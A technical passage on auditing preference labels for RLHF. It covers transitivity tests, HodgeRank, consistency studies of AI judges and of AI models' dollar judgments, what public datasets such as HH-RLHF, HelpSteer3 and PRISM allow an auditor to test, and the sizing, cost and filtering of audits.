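*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) defines several weaker conditions that statisticians also use. The table applies them to a case where A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time.

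| Condition | Requirement | A should beat C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | More often than not | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least as often as in the closer of the two comparisons | at least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least as often as in the more one-sided of the two | at least 80% |
| Bradley–Terry | Log-odds add | 85.7% |

The earlier result of 70, 70 and 72 per cent meets all three weaker conditions and fails only the last, so an auditor who only counts cycles would miss the failure. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests AI judges with a measure close to this chain test, predicting the third win rate from the other two and recording how far the observed rate is from the prediction.

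The chain test needs many labels for each pair. With 200 labels per pair, the shortfall in the example is about 2.8 standard errors. With 33, the number of people per cost in the Oklahoma data, it is only 1.1 standard errors, too few for the auditor to tell it from chance.

### Failures that no single rater commits

Labels usually come from many people, and pooling them can produce inconsistencies that appear in no single person's labels, even with only three raters.

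| Rater | Order, best first | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

A majority of raters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A even when each rater's own order is consistent. With three raters and three answers, such a cycle would occur about 6 per cent of the time if every order were equally likely. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, the chance of a majority cycle approaches 100 per cent as the number of answers grows.

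Pooling raters can produce choices that violate the Bradley–Terry model without forming a cycle. Suppose 56 per cent of raters see no difference between the answers and choose at random, while the other 44 per cent choose A over B and B over C about 95 per cent of the time. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Together they choose A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C 70 per cent, and A over C 72 per cent, as in the example above. The A-over-C figure can hardly be higher because the raters who see a difference already choose A nearly every time and the others guess.

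The auditor can rule out these explanations by having each rater judge all three pairs. Pooling people can't cause a cycle in one person's labels, though that person may still produce one by combining several criteria. *ELSPR (2025)*, a study of AI judges, gives the example of choosing whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities, which can create a cycle in the same way as pooling three raters. The study also gives another possible cause, which is that the answers are so similar that the judge can't reliably tell neighbouring ones apart.

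Researchers can easily construct such cycles from existing data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) did so with UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each answer on several qualities, by picking three answers that each beat another on a different quality. A person who weighs all the qualities together may still rank the three answers in a clear order, so these cycles don't show that anyone's overall preferences are cyclical.

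### How common cycles are

A judge who tosses a coin for each pair produces a cycle in 25 per cent of triples on average, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. A cycle rate of 15 per cent is therefore high, at three-fifths of the rate expected from random choices.

Most published measurements of cycles concern AI judges. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had several models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents and found that 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were circular. Yet between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the model. For one model, 30.4 per cent of the triples on the worst document were circular.

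Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, explain a measure from the 1940s that puts such numbers in context:

coefficient of consistency = 1 − (number of circular triples / largest possible number)

Eight summaries make 56 triples, of which at most 20 can be circular. On the worst document, the model's choices produced 17 circular triples, for a coefficient of 0.15. This is worse than chance, since coin tosses would produce 14 on average, for a coefficient of 0.30.

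The coefficient doesn't measure whether a judge would give the same labels again. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a judge who shuffles the answers into a random order each time and labels every pair to match. This judge never produces a cycle but has no preferences. They tested three AI models on ranking people who needed housing or emergency treatment. Llama was always the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs.

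Fewer cycles don't necessarily mean better judgments. Someone who always picks the longer answer, regardless of quality, will never have a cycle unless two answers are the same length. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), AI judges that reasoned step by step before ranking answers had more cycles than judges that didn't, but were more accurate.

Human evidence is harder to find. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 20 graduate-level raters to compare six answers to each of 50 questions. Every pair was shown in both orders, giving 30 judgments per question. They counted how many of the 30 would have to change to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The raters' judgments needed an average of 2.2 changes when the answers came from six models of very different ability and 6.5 when they all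 came from one capable model. Those of the best of 13 AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed 1.1 and 4.1 changes respectively.

Most of the changes that Feng and colleagues count have nothing to do with transitivity, although they conclude that human judgment "lacks strict transitivity". At least one judgment has to change whenever the two orders of a pair get contradictory judgments. On the harder questions, this happened in 33.2 per cent of the 15 pairs, which accounts for 5.0 of the 6.5 changes. On the easier questions, it accounts for nearly all the changes.

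The two orders also went to different people, so that raters wouldn't remember their earlier choice. A contradiction may therefore be a disagreement between two people, and the remaining 1.5 changes may come from pooling their answers. These results are good evidence that people disagree about similar answers, but they don't show how often one person's preferences are circular.

Feng and colleagues suggest that AI judges' criteria shift from pair to pair. When a model wrote down its criteria for a question before applying them to every pair, contradictions between the two orders fell by 16 per cent and the number of necessary changes fell by 11 per cent. Shifting criteria may therefore be part of the cause, but most of the inconsistency remained.

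### Splitting labels into a ranking and a remainder

Some inconsistency is almost inevitable, so an auditor needs to know how much of the data a ranking can explain. HodgeRank, a method from 2011, measures this by finding the scores whose differences best fit the observed comparisons and then examining what those scores leave unexplained. It can use any measure of preference strength. The table uses log-odds from the example with win rates of 70, 70 and 72 per cent.

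| Comparison | Observed log-odds | Explained by scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| C over A | −0.94 | −1.19 | 0.25 |

Gaps between scores always cancel out around a loop, so the middle column adds up to zero. The observed log-odds add up to about 0.75. The method spreads this amount equally over the three comparisons as a remainder, which represents a small circular preference on top of an ordinary ranking. To compare the sizes of the two parts, the auditor sums the squared entries for each. The remainder accounts for about 8 per cent of the total here. For the three raters whose majority preferences formed a cycle, the remainder accounts for the whole total, and the three answers get equal scores.

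With more than three answers, the remainder can have two parts. The curl is the inconsistency around triangles, where raters have compared all three pairs. The harmonic part is the inconsistency around longer loops that the comparisons don't divide into triangles. For example, raters might have compared A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D. If those four comparisons don't cancel out, the auditor can't trace the problem to a triangle. Collecting the missing comparisons would help, because the harmonic part disappears when raters have compared every pair.

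Pokharel and colleagues describe the coefficient of consistency as a one-number summary of the curl, which is only roughly right. The example in the table has a nonzero curl but no circular triple, so its coefficient is a perfect 1.

Even if everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, chance also produces some remainder. The auditor should therefore simulate labels from the fitted scores, with the same number of labels per pair, and check whether the real remainder is larger than the simulated ones.

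### Dollar judgments by six AI models

Ford, Bahk and colleagues ran chain tests on AI models' dollar judgments in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026). They did not test humans. Each model read a short description of a user, such as someone who wants a short flight but cares about price, and then answered questions about flights, apartments or hotels on that user's behalf.

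Models answered two kinds of question. In the first, they estimated the most the user would pay for a single item. In the second, they were given two items with their prices and estimated how much the price of the second would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $300 for a flight listed at $220, and up to $500 for a flight listed at $360. The first flight is worth $80 more to the user than it costs, and the second $140 more. In a direct comparison, the model should therefore answer that the price of the second would have to rise by $60.

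Besides this comparison with separate item values, the researchers ran one other test, which used a chain of comparisons. They asked the model to compare the first flight with an intermediate one, and the intermediate one with the second, then checked whether the two amounts added up to the amount it gave when it compared the first and second directly.

Each of six models answered 300 questions 15 times, always in a fresh conversation, for a total of 4,500 answers per model. Averaging over the 15 repetitions removes much of the randomness, so any difference that remains between two averages is a real inconsistency. The researchers also found the item values that best fitted all of a model's answers and measured how far the answers typically were from that fit. The last column gives this error as a percentage of the average listed price.

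| Model | Chains that failed (of 96) | Item-value comparisons that failed (of 48) | Reversals, chains / item values | Typical error: flights / apartments / hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 (69%) | 41 (85%) | 4 / 6 | 4.6% / 1.6% / 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 (53%) | 37 (77%) | 1 / 4 | 2.1% / 2.0% / 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 (39%) | 40 (83%) | 0 / 1 | 4.0% / 2.2% / 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 (40%) | 31 (65%) | 0 / 2 | 3.0% / 3.2% / 23.2% |
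| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (55%) | 42 (88%) | 2 / 5 | 4.9% / 6.1% / 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 (6%) | 20 (42%) | 0 / 1 | 5.0% / 2.8% / 44.9% |

A comparison failed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the discrepancy excluded zero. A reversal is more serious because the two methods favour different items, each by more than sampling error could explain.

Qwen probably gave the noisiest answers, which would explain why it appears to be the most consistent model. Noisy data make these tests easy to pass, as in the Oklahoma dispute. Qwen failed six of the 96 chains, and a perfectly consistent model would fail about five by chance. But its typical error for hotels was the largest of any model. For apartments, its error was larger than Claude's, yet Claude's was significant for all three user descriptions and Qwen's for none.

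Ford and colleagues divided the questions into nine groups, one for each user description, and tested whether any set of item values could explain all the answers in a group. No model passed overall. Five models failed in all nine groups, and Qwen failed in four.

The failures were often too small to affect a choice. Only 7 of the 576 chain comparisons and 19 of the 288 item-value comparisons were reversals. Larger errors didn't lead to more reversals. After allowing for sampling error, the discrepancy with item values was at least a quarter of the price in 37 of 72 hotel comparisons, but only one of the 72 was a reversal. Flights had far smaller discrepancies but 12 reversals. The hotels ranged from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so in most choices one option was probably so clearly preferred that even a large error wouldn't change the choice.

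The typical errors are hard to compare between domains because the researchers could adjust 19 item values to fit 38 answers about flights, but only three to fit 23 answers about hotels. That difference alone would have made the flight answers look more consistent.

A smaller experiment split four gradual changes, in floor area or travel time, into more and more steps. For every model, the chain error was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. GPT-5.5's error rose from 5.8 per cent of the price with 2 steps to 11.6 per cent with 16, and GPT-OSS's rose from 8.3 to 36.2 per cent. This is possibly because a model gives a round amount, such as $10, for any small improvement, and these amounts add up. An auditor who estimates a large difference between answers by adding up many small ones could have the same problem.

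Some failures may not reflect a flaw in the models' answers. The tests assume that a dollar matters equally at every price, so they don't allow for a tight budget. A user who can't spend more than $2,500 a month on rent might value two large apartments at $2,500 each but still prefer one of them. The models were also answering for imaginary users, and nobody knows whether real people would be more consistent, so Ford and colleagues recommend putting the same questions to humans.

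### Scores against choices

The comparison with item values is a convergent-validity test because it checks whether two question formats give the same result, without assuming that either is correct. An equivalent test for preference labels would have raters score some answers one at a time and later choose between pairs of the same answers. A rater who scored A at 80 and B at 60 should usually choose A, and do so more reliably than if the scores had been 72 and 70.

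Feng and colleagues made this comparison for AI judges. On the easier questions, scores and choices agreed between 46 and 78 per cent of the time, depending on the model. On the harder ones, the best model, GPT-5-Chat, reached only 41.5 per cent.

Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how reliable each format is on its own. GPT-5-Chat chose a different answer on 44 per cent of the harder pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, so its choices were unlikely to agree closely with those from any other format. As with repeated items, even fairly accurate formats will often disagree. If two formats each pick a rater's true favourite 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors, they will agree on only 68 per cent of pairs. The auditor should repeat some items within each format and compare the agreement between formats with the agreement within them.

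Ties can also lower the agreement between scores and choices. On the easier safety questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores and choices agreed just 34 per cent of the time, but it contradicted itself on only 10 per cent of pairs, so unreliable choices can't explain the low agreement. It may have given full marks to several acceptable answers and then preferred one when it had to compare them. Two equal scores don't contradict a slight preference, so the auditor should count ties separately from cases where the rejected answer scored higher.

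The human raters in that study only made choices. Kirk and colleagues' follow-up of PRISM participants allows a limited comparison of question formats in people, who chose between first answers, scored whole conversations and made hypothetical bids. The individually trained chatbot came out slightly ahead of the one trained on everybody's labels on all three measures. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but it is between averages for two chatbots, and the choices covered first answers while the scores covered whole conversations. It doesn't show that a person who scores one answer higher would also choose it.

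If the formats still disagree after the auditor has allowed for noise and ties, the direction of the disagreement may reveal the cause. A rater may not notice that a recipe lacks a step until a complete one appears beside it. In that case, choices should favour the complete recipe more than scores do, and pointing out the missing step before asking for scores should remove the disagreement. A comparison can also draw attention to trivial differences, such as which answer has more headings. Agreement between formats does not rule out a shared bias, since a rater who likes long answers will tend both to score them highly and to choose them.

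## Which tests existing datasets allow

An auditor can compare a rater's scores with the same rater's choices only if the dataset contains both and shows who gave them. Most public datasets contain far less. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), an analyst typically gets the prompt, the answers, the label and often the time. Some datasets identify the rater, but many don't. They usually lack records of workload, breaks and what the rater had seen beforehand.

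### The records each test needs

| Test | Records the auditor needs | Records that make the result clearer |
|---|---|---|
| Known order | Answers with a controlled difference | Rater identifiers, display order |
| Repeated items | Repeated items, rater identifiers | Strength of preference |
| Position on the screen | Display order | The same pair in both orders |
| Scope | Answers with several levels of a controlled difference | Strength of preference |
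| Income | A price or a budget for the rater | Rater identifiers, a survey of raters |
| Stated priorities | A survey of raters, rater identifiers | Many labels per rater |
| Cycles and chains | Choices between every pair of three or more answers to one prompt | Rater identifiers |
| Scores against choices | The same answers in both formats, rater identifiers | Repeats within each format |

A rater identifier can be a random code, as long as it stays the same across all of a rater's labels. Without an identifier, the auditor can't match the priorities raters report in a survey to their labels, however detailed the survey is.

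Cycles and adding-up failures can appear only when raters compare answers in separate pairs. Having three answers to a prompt isn't enough if the rater scores each one. With scores of 80, 60 and 50, the first answer beats the second, the second beats the third and the first has to beat the third, whatever the rater really thinks. The gaps of 20 and 10 also have to add up to 30.

### One anonymous label per prompt

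HH-RLHF, a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, contains almost none of these records. According to *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), each example is a conversation with two candidate final answers, one chosen and one rejected. A copy on the data site Baselight has only two columns, for the chosen and rejected options, so an auditor can't tell who made the choice, how strong the preference was or which answer was on the left.

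Adding more prompts with one anonymous label each doesn't show whether raters would repeat their choices. In a dataset of a million such prompts, each with a correct answer and an answer containing one false date, the correct answer might win 70 per cent of the time. Perhaps 70 per cent of raters always prefer the correct answer and the other 30 per cent always prefer the false one, say because it sounds more confident. Or perhaps every rater picks the correct answer with a probability of 70 per cent. If they saw the same pair again, all raters would repeat their choice in the first case, but only 58 per cent would in the second. Both cases produce the same data, and ten million prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the 70 per cent.

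Searching the file for similar prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Two similar prompts may come from different people, so opposite choices may only show that people disagree. Hiring new raters to label a sample again wouldn't help, since that would test the new raters, not the original ones.

The auditor can still estimate how much errors, length and headings affect choices, and a large dataset makes these estimates precise. But the estimates are averages over unknown people, so they can't show whether any one person was consistent.

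### Seven public datasets

The table covers HH-RLHF and six other datasets. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes one of them, MultiPref, as having human choices between two answers, with the rater's identity and the time taken. "Pooled" means the auditor can describe the raters only as a group. Raters don't pay for answers in any of the datasets, so none allows an income test.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Possible now, with identified raters | Possible only on pooled data | Not possible with the existing labels |
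|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | None | Effects of length, errors and other features | Repeats, position, priorities, cycles |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | People | None | Features, position, strength of preference | Repeats, priorities, cycles |
| MultiPref | People | Features, strength, overall against detailed judgments | Agreement between raters | Cycles on most prompts |
| PRISM | People | Stated priorities, a few accidental repeats | Precise weights on features | Cycles, graded damage |
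| PluriHarms | People | Graded harm, stated values, a few similar prompts | Agreement on each prompt | Any test on answers, cycles |
| Community Alignment | People | Features, survey responses | Agreement on shared prompts | Strength, cycles, chains |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Features, for this one rater | None, since there is only one rater | Comparisons between raters, cycles |

HelpSteer3-Preference, part of NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* collection, has more information than HH-RLHF but still provides no way to track a rater across records. According to the collection's documentation, each record has two answers and up to three individual scores from −3 to 3, each with a short reason. The published fields and examples include no rater identifiers, so an auditor can see that three people disagreed about a pair but not how the same people judged other pairs.

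The dataset does allow a pooled test of position, because a negative score always means that the rater preferred the first answer. The average over all 40,476 pairs is −0.003, which shows almost no lean, but the average over the 8,857 pairs about code is −0.128. By a rough calculation, that is six standard errors from zero, although it is only 7 per cent of a standard deviation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* suggests that such leans may arise because raters favour one side or because better models appeared on that side more often. The auditor could separate these explanations only if some raters had seen the same pair in the opposite order.

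Tests of agreement between raters have a more serious problem, because NVIDIA filtered the labels for agreement. Three to five people judged each pair, but NVIDIA kept only the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Each rater had to favour one answer, because the scale for individual raters had no zero, so at least three of any five raters must favour the same answer. Three scores favouring the same answer are always within two points of one another, so the filter would keep every pair judged by five people, even if they all guessed at random. The reported agreement of 0.89, on a measure where 1 is perfect, is partly a result of this selection, as the paper acknowledges. A proper test would need the unfiltered labels.

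HelpSteer3 also includes 14,461 answers that people rewrote in response to feedback. An auditor could use some of these to make items with a known order, but would have to choose them carefully, because many edits change several things at once. A smaller part of the collection contains 3,274 pairs of "good" and "bad" edits. "Good" means only that the edit follows the feedback, and NVIDIA warns that a bad edit may still improve the answer.

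MultiPref comes closer to what an auditor needs. Its raters judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and said whether their preference was clear or slight. An auditor can therefore run a version of the dominated-option test without collecting new data, because a rater who prefers A on all three qualities should rarely prefer B overall. Some exceptions would be reasonable, for example if B is much better written. But at least half of the prompts can't have a complete triple, because a triple needs three pairs and MultiPref has only 10,461 pairs for 5,323 prompts.

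PRISM is the best of the seven for testing stated priorities. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely describe their raters in as much detail as PRISM does. But the median rater had only six conversations, so an auditor can learn about groups of raters but very little about any one rater, as Chen and colleagues found. PRISM also has some "EMPTY STRING" placeholders where a prompt or answer should be. The auditor should remove these before searching for repeats, because any two would look like identical answers.

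*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a large dataset in which the median rater has 26 conversations. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Both features help with validity tests, but 66 per cent of the comparisons are not in English, so an auditor who counts caution phrases would need a list for each language.

Its main weakness is that raters only picked the best of four answers. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that this leaves the order of the other three unknown. Pooling raters doesn't make a chain test possible, even if they all saw the same four answers. If 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of them pick A, B, C and D, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model puts A's score ln(40 / 30) above B's, B's ln(30 / 20) above C's, and C's ln(20 / 10) above D's. Some set of scores will fit any four shares exactly,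 so the test could never detect an inconsistency.

PluriHarms allows a kind of scope test, because an AI model wrote its prompts at different levels of harm. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.59 between the intended level and the average human rating, where 1 would mean the two orders match exactly. Most of the prompts come from the middle levels, which tends to lower this figure. An auditor can repeat the test for each rater. Comparing only prompts from the same seed would be cleaner, because prompts from different seeds also differ in subject. A mismatch could also mean that the AI model misjudged the harm.

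Li and colleagues also included raters' income in their regressions, and it didn't significantly predict ratings. This result is neither a pass nor a failure, because raters didn't have to give up any money for their ratings.

### Asking an AI rater again

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which scored several answers to each prompt. Because GPT-4 is the only rater, an auditor doesn't need rater identifiers but can't run the test of stated priorities, which compares raters with different priorities.

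A big advantage of AI labels is that an auditor can collect more of them later. Kirk and colleagues brought back some PRISM participants, but most people who labelled an old dataset will be impossible to find or expensive to hire again. A model can judge 1,000 pairs in both orders, five times each, in an afternoon. At one cent per query, those 10,000 judgments would cost $100, compared with $5,000 for the same number of human labels at 50 cents each. For UltraFeedback, the auditor could also add damaged copies and complete triples, and compare new choices with the old scores.

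This works only if the auditor can use the same model version, instructions and settings that produced the labels. A newer version is a different rater, so its consistency is not evidence about the older version's labels.

Repeated judgments from a model are cheap, but they don't reveal a consistent bias. *HelpSteer3-Preference* cites evidence that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers, and asking it ten times would produce the same preference each time. To test for this bias, an auditor has to change the answers, for example by rewriting GPT-4's in another model's style.

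### A small audit module

For a new human dataset, the best time to add the missing records is during collection. As an example, a developer hires 200 raters, each of whom labels 250 ordinary pairs. The developer could add this module:

| Part of the module | Labels per rater | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | 15 | Ordinary pairs from earlier in the session, half with the answers swapped |
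| Damaged copies | 5 | An ordinary answer against a copy with one obvious fault |
| Graded defects | 8 | Two copies each with one, two, four and eight errors, all on different prompts |
| Complete triples | 6 | Every pair from two sets of three answers |
| Survey | none | Five minutes on priorities and background |

All 200 raters judge the same two triples, which gives 200 labels for each pair. That should be enough for the chain test, and the auditor can also check whether any individual's choices are circular. The answers in a triple should be fairly close in quality, because the auditor can learn almost nothing about the size of a preference from unanimous choices. For the other parts, the developer should use many different prompts, because a thousand labels on ten prompts would mostly measure raters' views of those ten.

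A computer should assign the items at random. If the project manager gives the copies with eight errors to the most experienced raters, a difference in skill will look like sensitivity to scope. Ordinary tiredness would also distort the test if the worst copies always came last. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long periods of stressful labelling could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, though they present this as a hypothesis and offer no direct evidence.

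Raters shouldn't know which items are tests, or they may take more care over those than over the rest. The developer can tell them beforehand that the project includes quality checks without identifying the items. The damaged copies also have to look like ordinary answers, so they shouldn't all be about history or all have the error in the last sentence.

Deciding when to give the survey is harder. Raters who state their priorities before labeling may try to make their labels match. If they take the survey afterwards, they may base their stated priorities on the labels they just gave. The developer could survey half of the raters before labeling and half after, and check whether the relation between stated priorities and labels differs between the two groups.

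The developer should save the display order, the time, the strength of each preference and a random code for each rater, and keep the labels that quality filters would remove. A public release may need broader age or income bands, because a code combined with detailed survey answers could identify a rater.

### How many comparisons an audit needs

The number of labels depends on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. Take an auditor who expects raters to prefer the original over a one-error copy 70 per cent of the time, and over a two-error copy 75 per cent of the time. The usual standard allows a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and requires an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting one that does. The number of independent comparisons for each copy is then about:

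n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent power. The result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,250 comparisons per group. Larger differences need far fewer comparisons. Telling 70 per cent from 80 per cent takes about 290 per group, and telling 60 per cent from 85 per cent takes about 50.

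These figures assume independent comparisons, but labels from the same rater are correlated. A careless rater is careless on many items, so their fiftieth label adds less information than a new rater's first. If each rater contributes m labels to one group, and the correlation between two labels from the same rater is ρ, the required number of comparisons is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times as large.

With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, and the auditor needs about 4,300 labels per group from 86 raters. With ten labels per rater, the multiplier is 1.45, and about 1,800 labels from 181 raters are enough, so it is better to spread an audit over many raters. The multiplier is smaller if every rater sees both kinds of copy, because a general habit such as guessing then affects both groups and partly cancels out.

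The module above produces 400 labels at each level of damage. That is enough to distinguish one error from eight easily if the win rates are near 60 and 85 per cent. Around a win rate of 70 per cent, the module can detect differences of about nine percentage points, but it is too small to distinguish 70 per cent from 75.

### Why finding no difference isn't a pass

An auditor with only 100 comparisons per group would detect the difference between 70 and 75 per cent about 12 per cent of the time. In a scope test, an auditor who misses a real difference might call the raters insensitive when the audit was too small.

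In a test of position, raters pass if the original answer wins as often on the left as on the right. With 100 comparisons on each side, a bias of five percentage points would usually go undetected, so a developer who wanted a pass could get one by keeping the audit small and treating a nonsignificant difference as no difference. Even if the original won exactly 70 per cent of the time on both sides, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −13 to +13 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out a five-point bias.

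To claim a pass, the auditor should decide beforehand how large a bias would be acceptable and show that the true bias is probably smaller. If the limit is five points, the usual method requires the whole 90 per cent confidence interval to lie between −5 and +5. If there is no bias and the win rate is 70 per cent, the audit needs about 1,440 independent comparisons on each side for an 80 per cent chance of passing. An audit that can't reach that size should report its confidence interval and call the result inconclusive.

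Running many tests also raises the risk of a false positive. If the raters have no faults and the auditor runs eight independent tests at the 5 per cent level, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will show a failure. The auditor should therefore name the most important tests in advance.

### What an audit costs

Developers may object that these tests are too expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that testing everything would be, but say that even a small set of repeated items can provide useful information. They say nobody yet knows how small an audit can be and still noticeably improve the data.

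The module above adds 34 labels for each of 200 raters. At 50 cents a label, that costs $3,400. Paying the raters $15 an hour for a survey that takes them five minutes each adds $250. Writing the damaged answers adds another $1,800, if about 60 prompts take half an hour each at $60 an hour. The total is $5,450, which adds 22 per cent to the $25,000 cost of the ordinary labels.

The same audit would add only about 2 per cent for a dataset ten times as large. An audit's precision depends on how many labels it includes and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, much as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. A developer with 2,000 raters can therefore give the module to a random 200 of them. This is enough to learn whether raters as a group respond to errors, but it won't identify careless individuals among the other 1,800. To identify them, the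 developer would need to give every rater at least the repeated items and a few damaged copies.

PluriHarms shows that a dataset with good records can be cheap. Its 100 raters took a median of 65 minutes, including the questionnaires, and earned $15 an hour. If the average time was close to the median, all 15,000 ratings cost roughly $1,600 in pay, or 11 cents each. Long answers take more time to judge than one-sentence prompts, and specialists charge more, but the rater codes and random order added almost nothing to the cost.

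## Removing, reweighting or re-asking labels that fail

Deleting the labels that fail an audit is usually the developer's cheapest option. Health economists have argued for two decades about whether deleting failed responses is legitimate, because their choice experiments often include a dominated option and some people always pick it.

### Deleting "irrational" responses

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, advise caution about deleting people who failed a validity test or seemed to decide everything on a single feature, as some researchers had done. They argue that some of these responses are valid preferences that the researcher didn't expect, so deleting them may impose the researcher's own preferences on the data. Deletion can also leave an unrepresentative sample and make the estimates less precise. They add that random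 utility theory may be able to cope with such responses. Models in this family, including Bradley–Terry, already treat every choice as partly random.

Interviews give some support to this view. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle, in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, asked people to think aloud during a choice experiment. The usual tests classed some respondents as irrational even though their spoken reasoning made sense. People who picked a seemingly worse option had often inferred something that the description didn't mention. For example, someone might avoid the cheaper of two clinics because they assume its doctors are worse. Similarly, if an auditor damages a recipe by deleting a step, an experienced cook rating the two versions may prefer the damaged one because the step was unnecessary.

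Other failures are slips. In *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?*, 8 of 274 people chose a dominated health programme. One of them chose the more expensive programme and explained that it "costs less". The choice was a mistake, but wanting the cheaper programme was sensible, so there is little reason to discard this person's other answers. *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* kept everyone in its sample, although 3 to 8 per cent of each group of students had chosen a dominated option.

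The case for excluding labels is much stronger when raters aren't reading at all. Suppose 20 per cent of raters guess. If the others choose the better answer 60 per cent of the time on a hard pair and 95 per cent on an easy one, the pooled figures are 58 and 86 per cent. The better answer still ranks first in both pairs, but the gap between the answers' Bradley–Terry scores shrinks by about 20 per cent on the hard pair and 38 per cent on the easy one. The model can't correct for this without information about who guessed.

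Failing one item is poor evidence that a rater is guessing. Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026), in *Guidance or Misdirection?*, point out that tests with a dominated option miss many inattentive people and catch many attentive ones. Suppose one rater in ten guesses, and the rest are careful but fail a damaged-copy item 5 per cent of the time. If a developer uses one such item and excludes everyone who fails it, half of the guessers will be caught, and 47 per cent of the excluded raters will be careful ones. If the developer uses five items and excludes anyone who fails at least two, 81 per cent of the guessers will be caught and 2 per cent of the careful raters will be lost.

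### What filtering did to PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority harm judgment for 18.6 per cent of prompts and raises the average rating by over 13 points. Both figures seem to overstate the filter's effect.

The researchers split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, using the ratio of variances within harm themes. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above or below 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 per cent, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure probably measures how often the two halves disagree. The 13 points are also the difference between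 the halves, and dropping one of two equal halves moves the overall average by only half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

Dropping half of the raters at random would also have changed some verdicts, but the analysis doesn't include that comparison. Verdicts in PluriHarms are easy to flip because Li and colleagues chose most of its prompts from the middle levels of harm. Even so, a change of 11 per cent would matter to a developer who used the majority verdict to decide what a chatbot should refuse.

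The filter mostly removes lenient judgments. This may help if the lenient raters were careless, but the limits of the scale alone can make lenient raters look inconsistent. In the earlier example with three imaginary raters, the filter would drop the lenient one first and raise the average rating from 50 to 65 without improving the data. A developer should therefore compare the scores of dropped and kept raters before accepting a filter, and be suspicious if the filter removes one side of a disagreement.

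Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. A fair test would be to train one reward model on all the labels, one on the filtered labels and one on a random sample of the same size as the filtered set. New raters would then compare answers from chatbots trained with each reward model.

### Labels that a fitted model finds unlikely

Filtering by rater is impossible in a dataset such as HH-RLHF, which doesn't identify its raters. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) offers a method that needs only the labels. It is a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. The chatbot's probabilities imply a score for each answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into the probability, p, that a rater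 would give the recorded label.

Ordinary DPO adjusts the chatbot most on labels to which the chatbot assigns a low probability, p. A label with p = 0.1 gets nine times the weight of one with p = 0.9. Hölder-DPO, a newer version, multiplies this weight by p² at its usual setting, so the label with p = 0.1 gets only a ninth of the weight of the other. Wrong labels therefore lose their influence as training lowers their p. After training, a formula estimates what share of the labels are wrong, and the method flags that share, starting with the lowest values of p.

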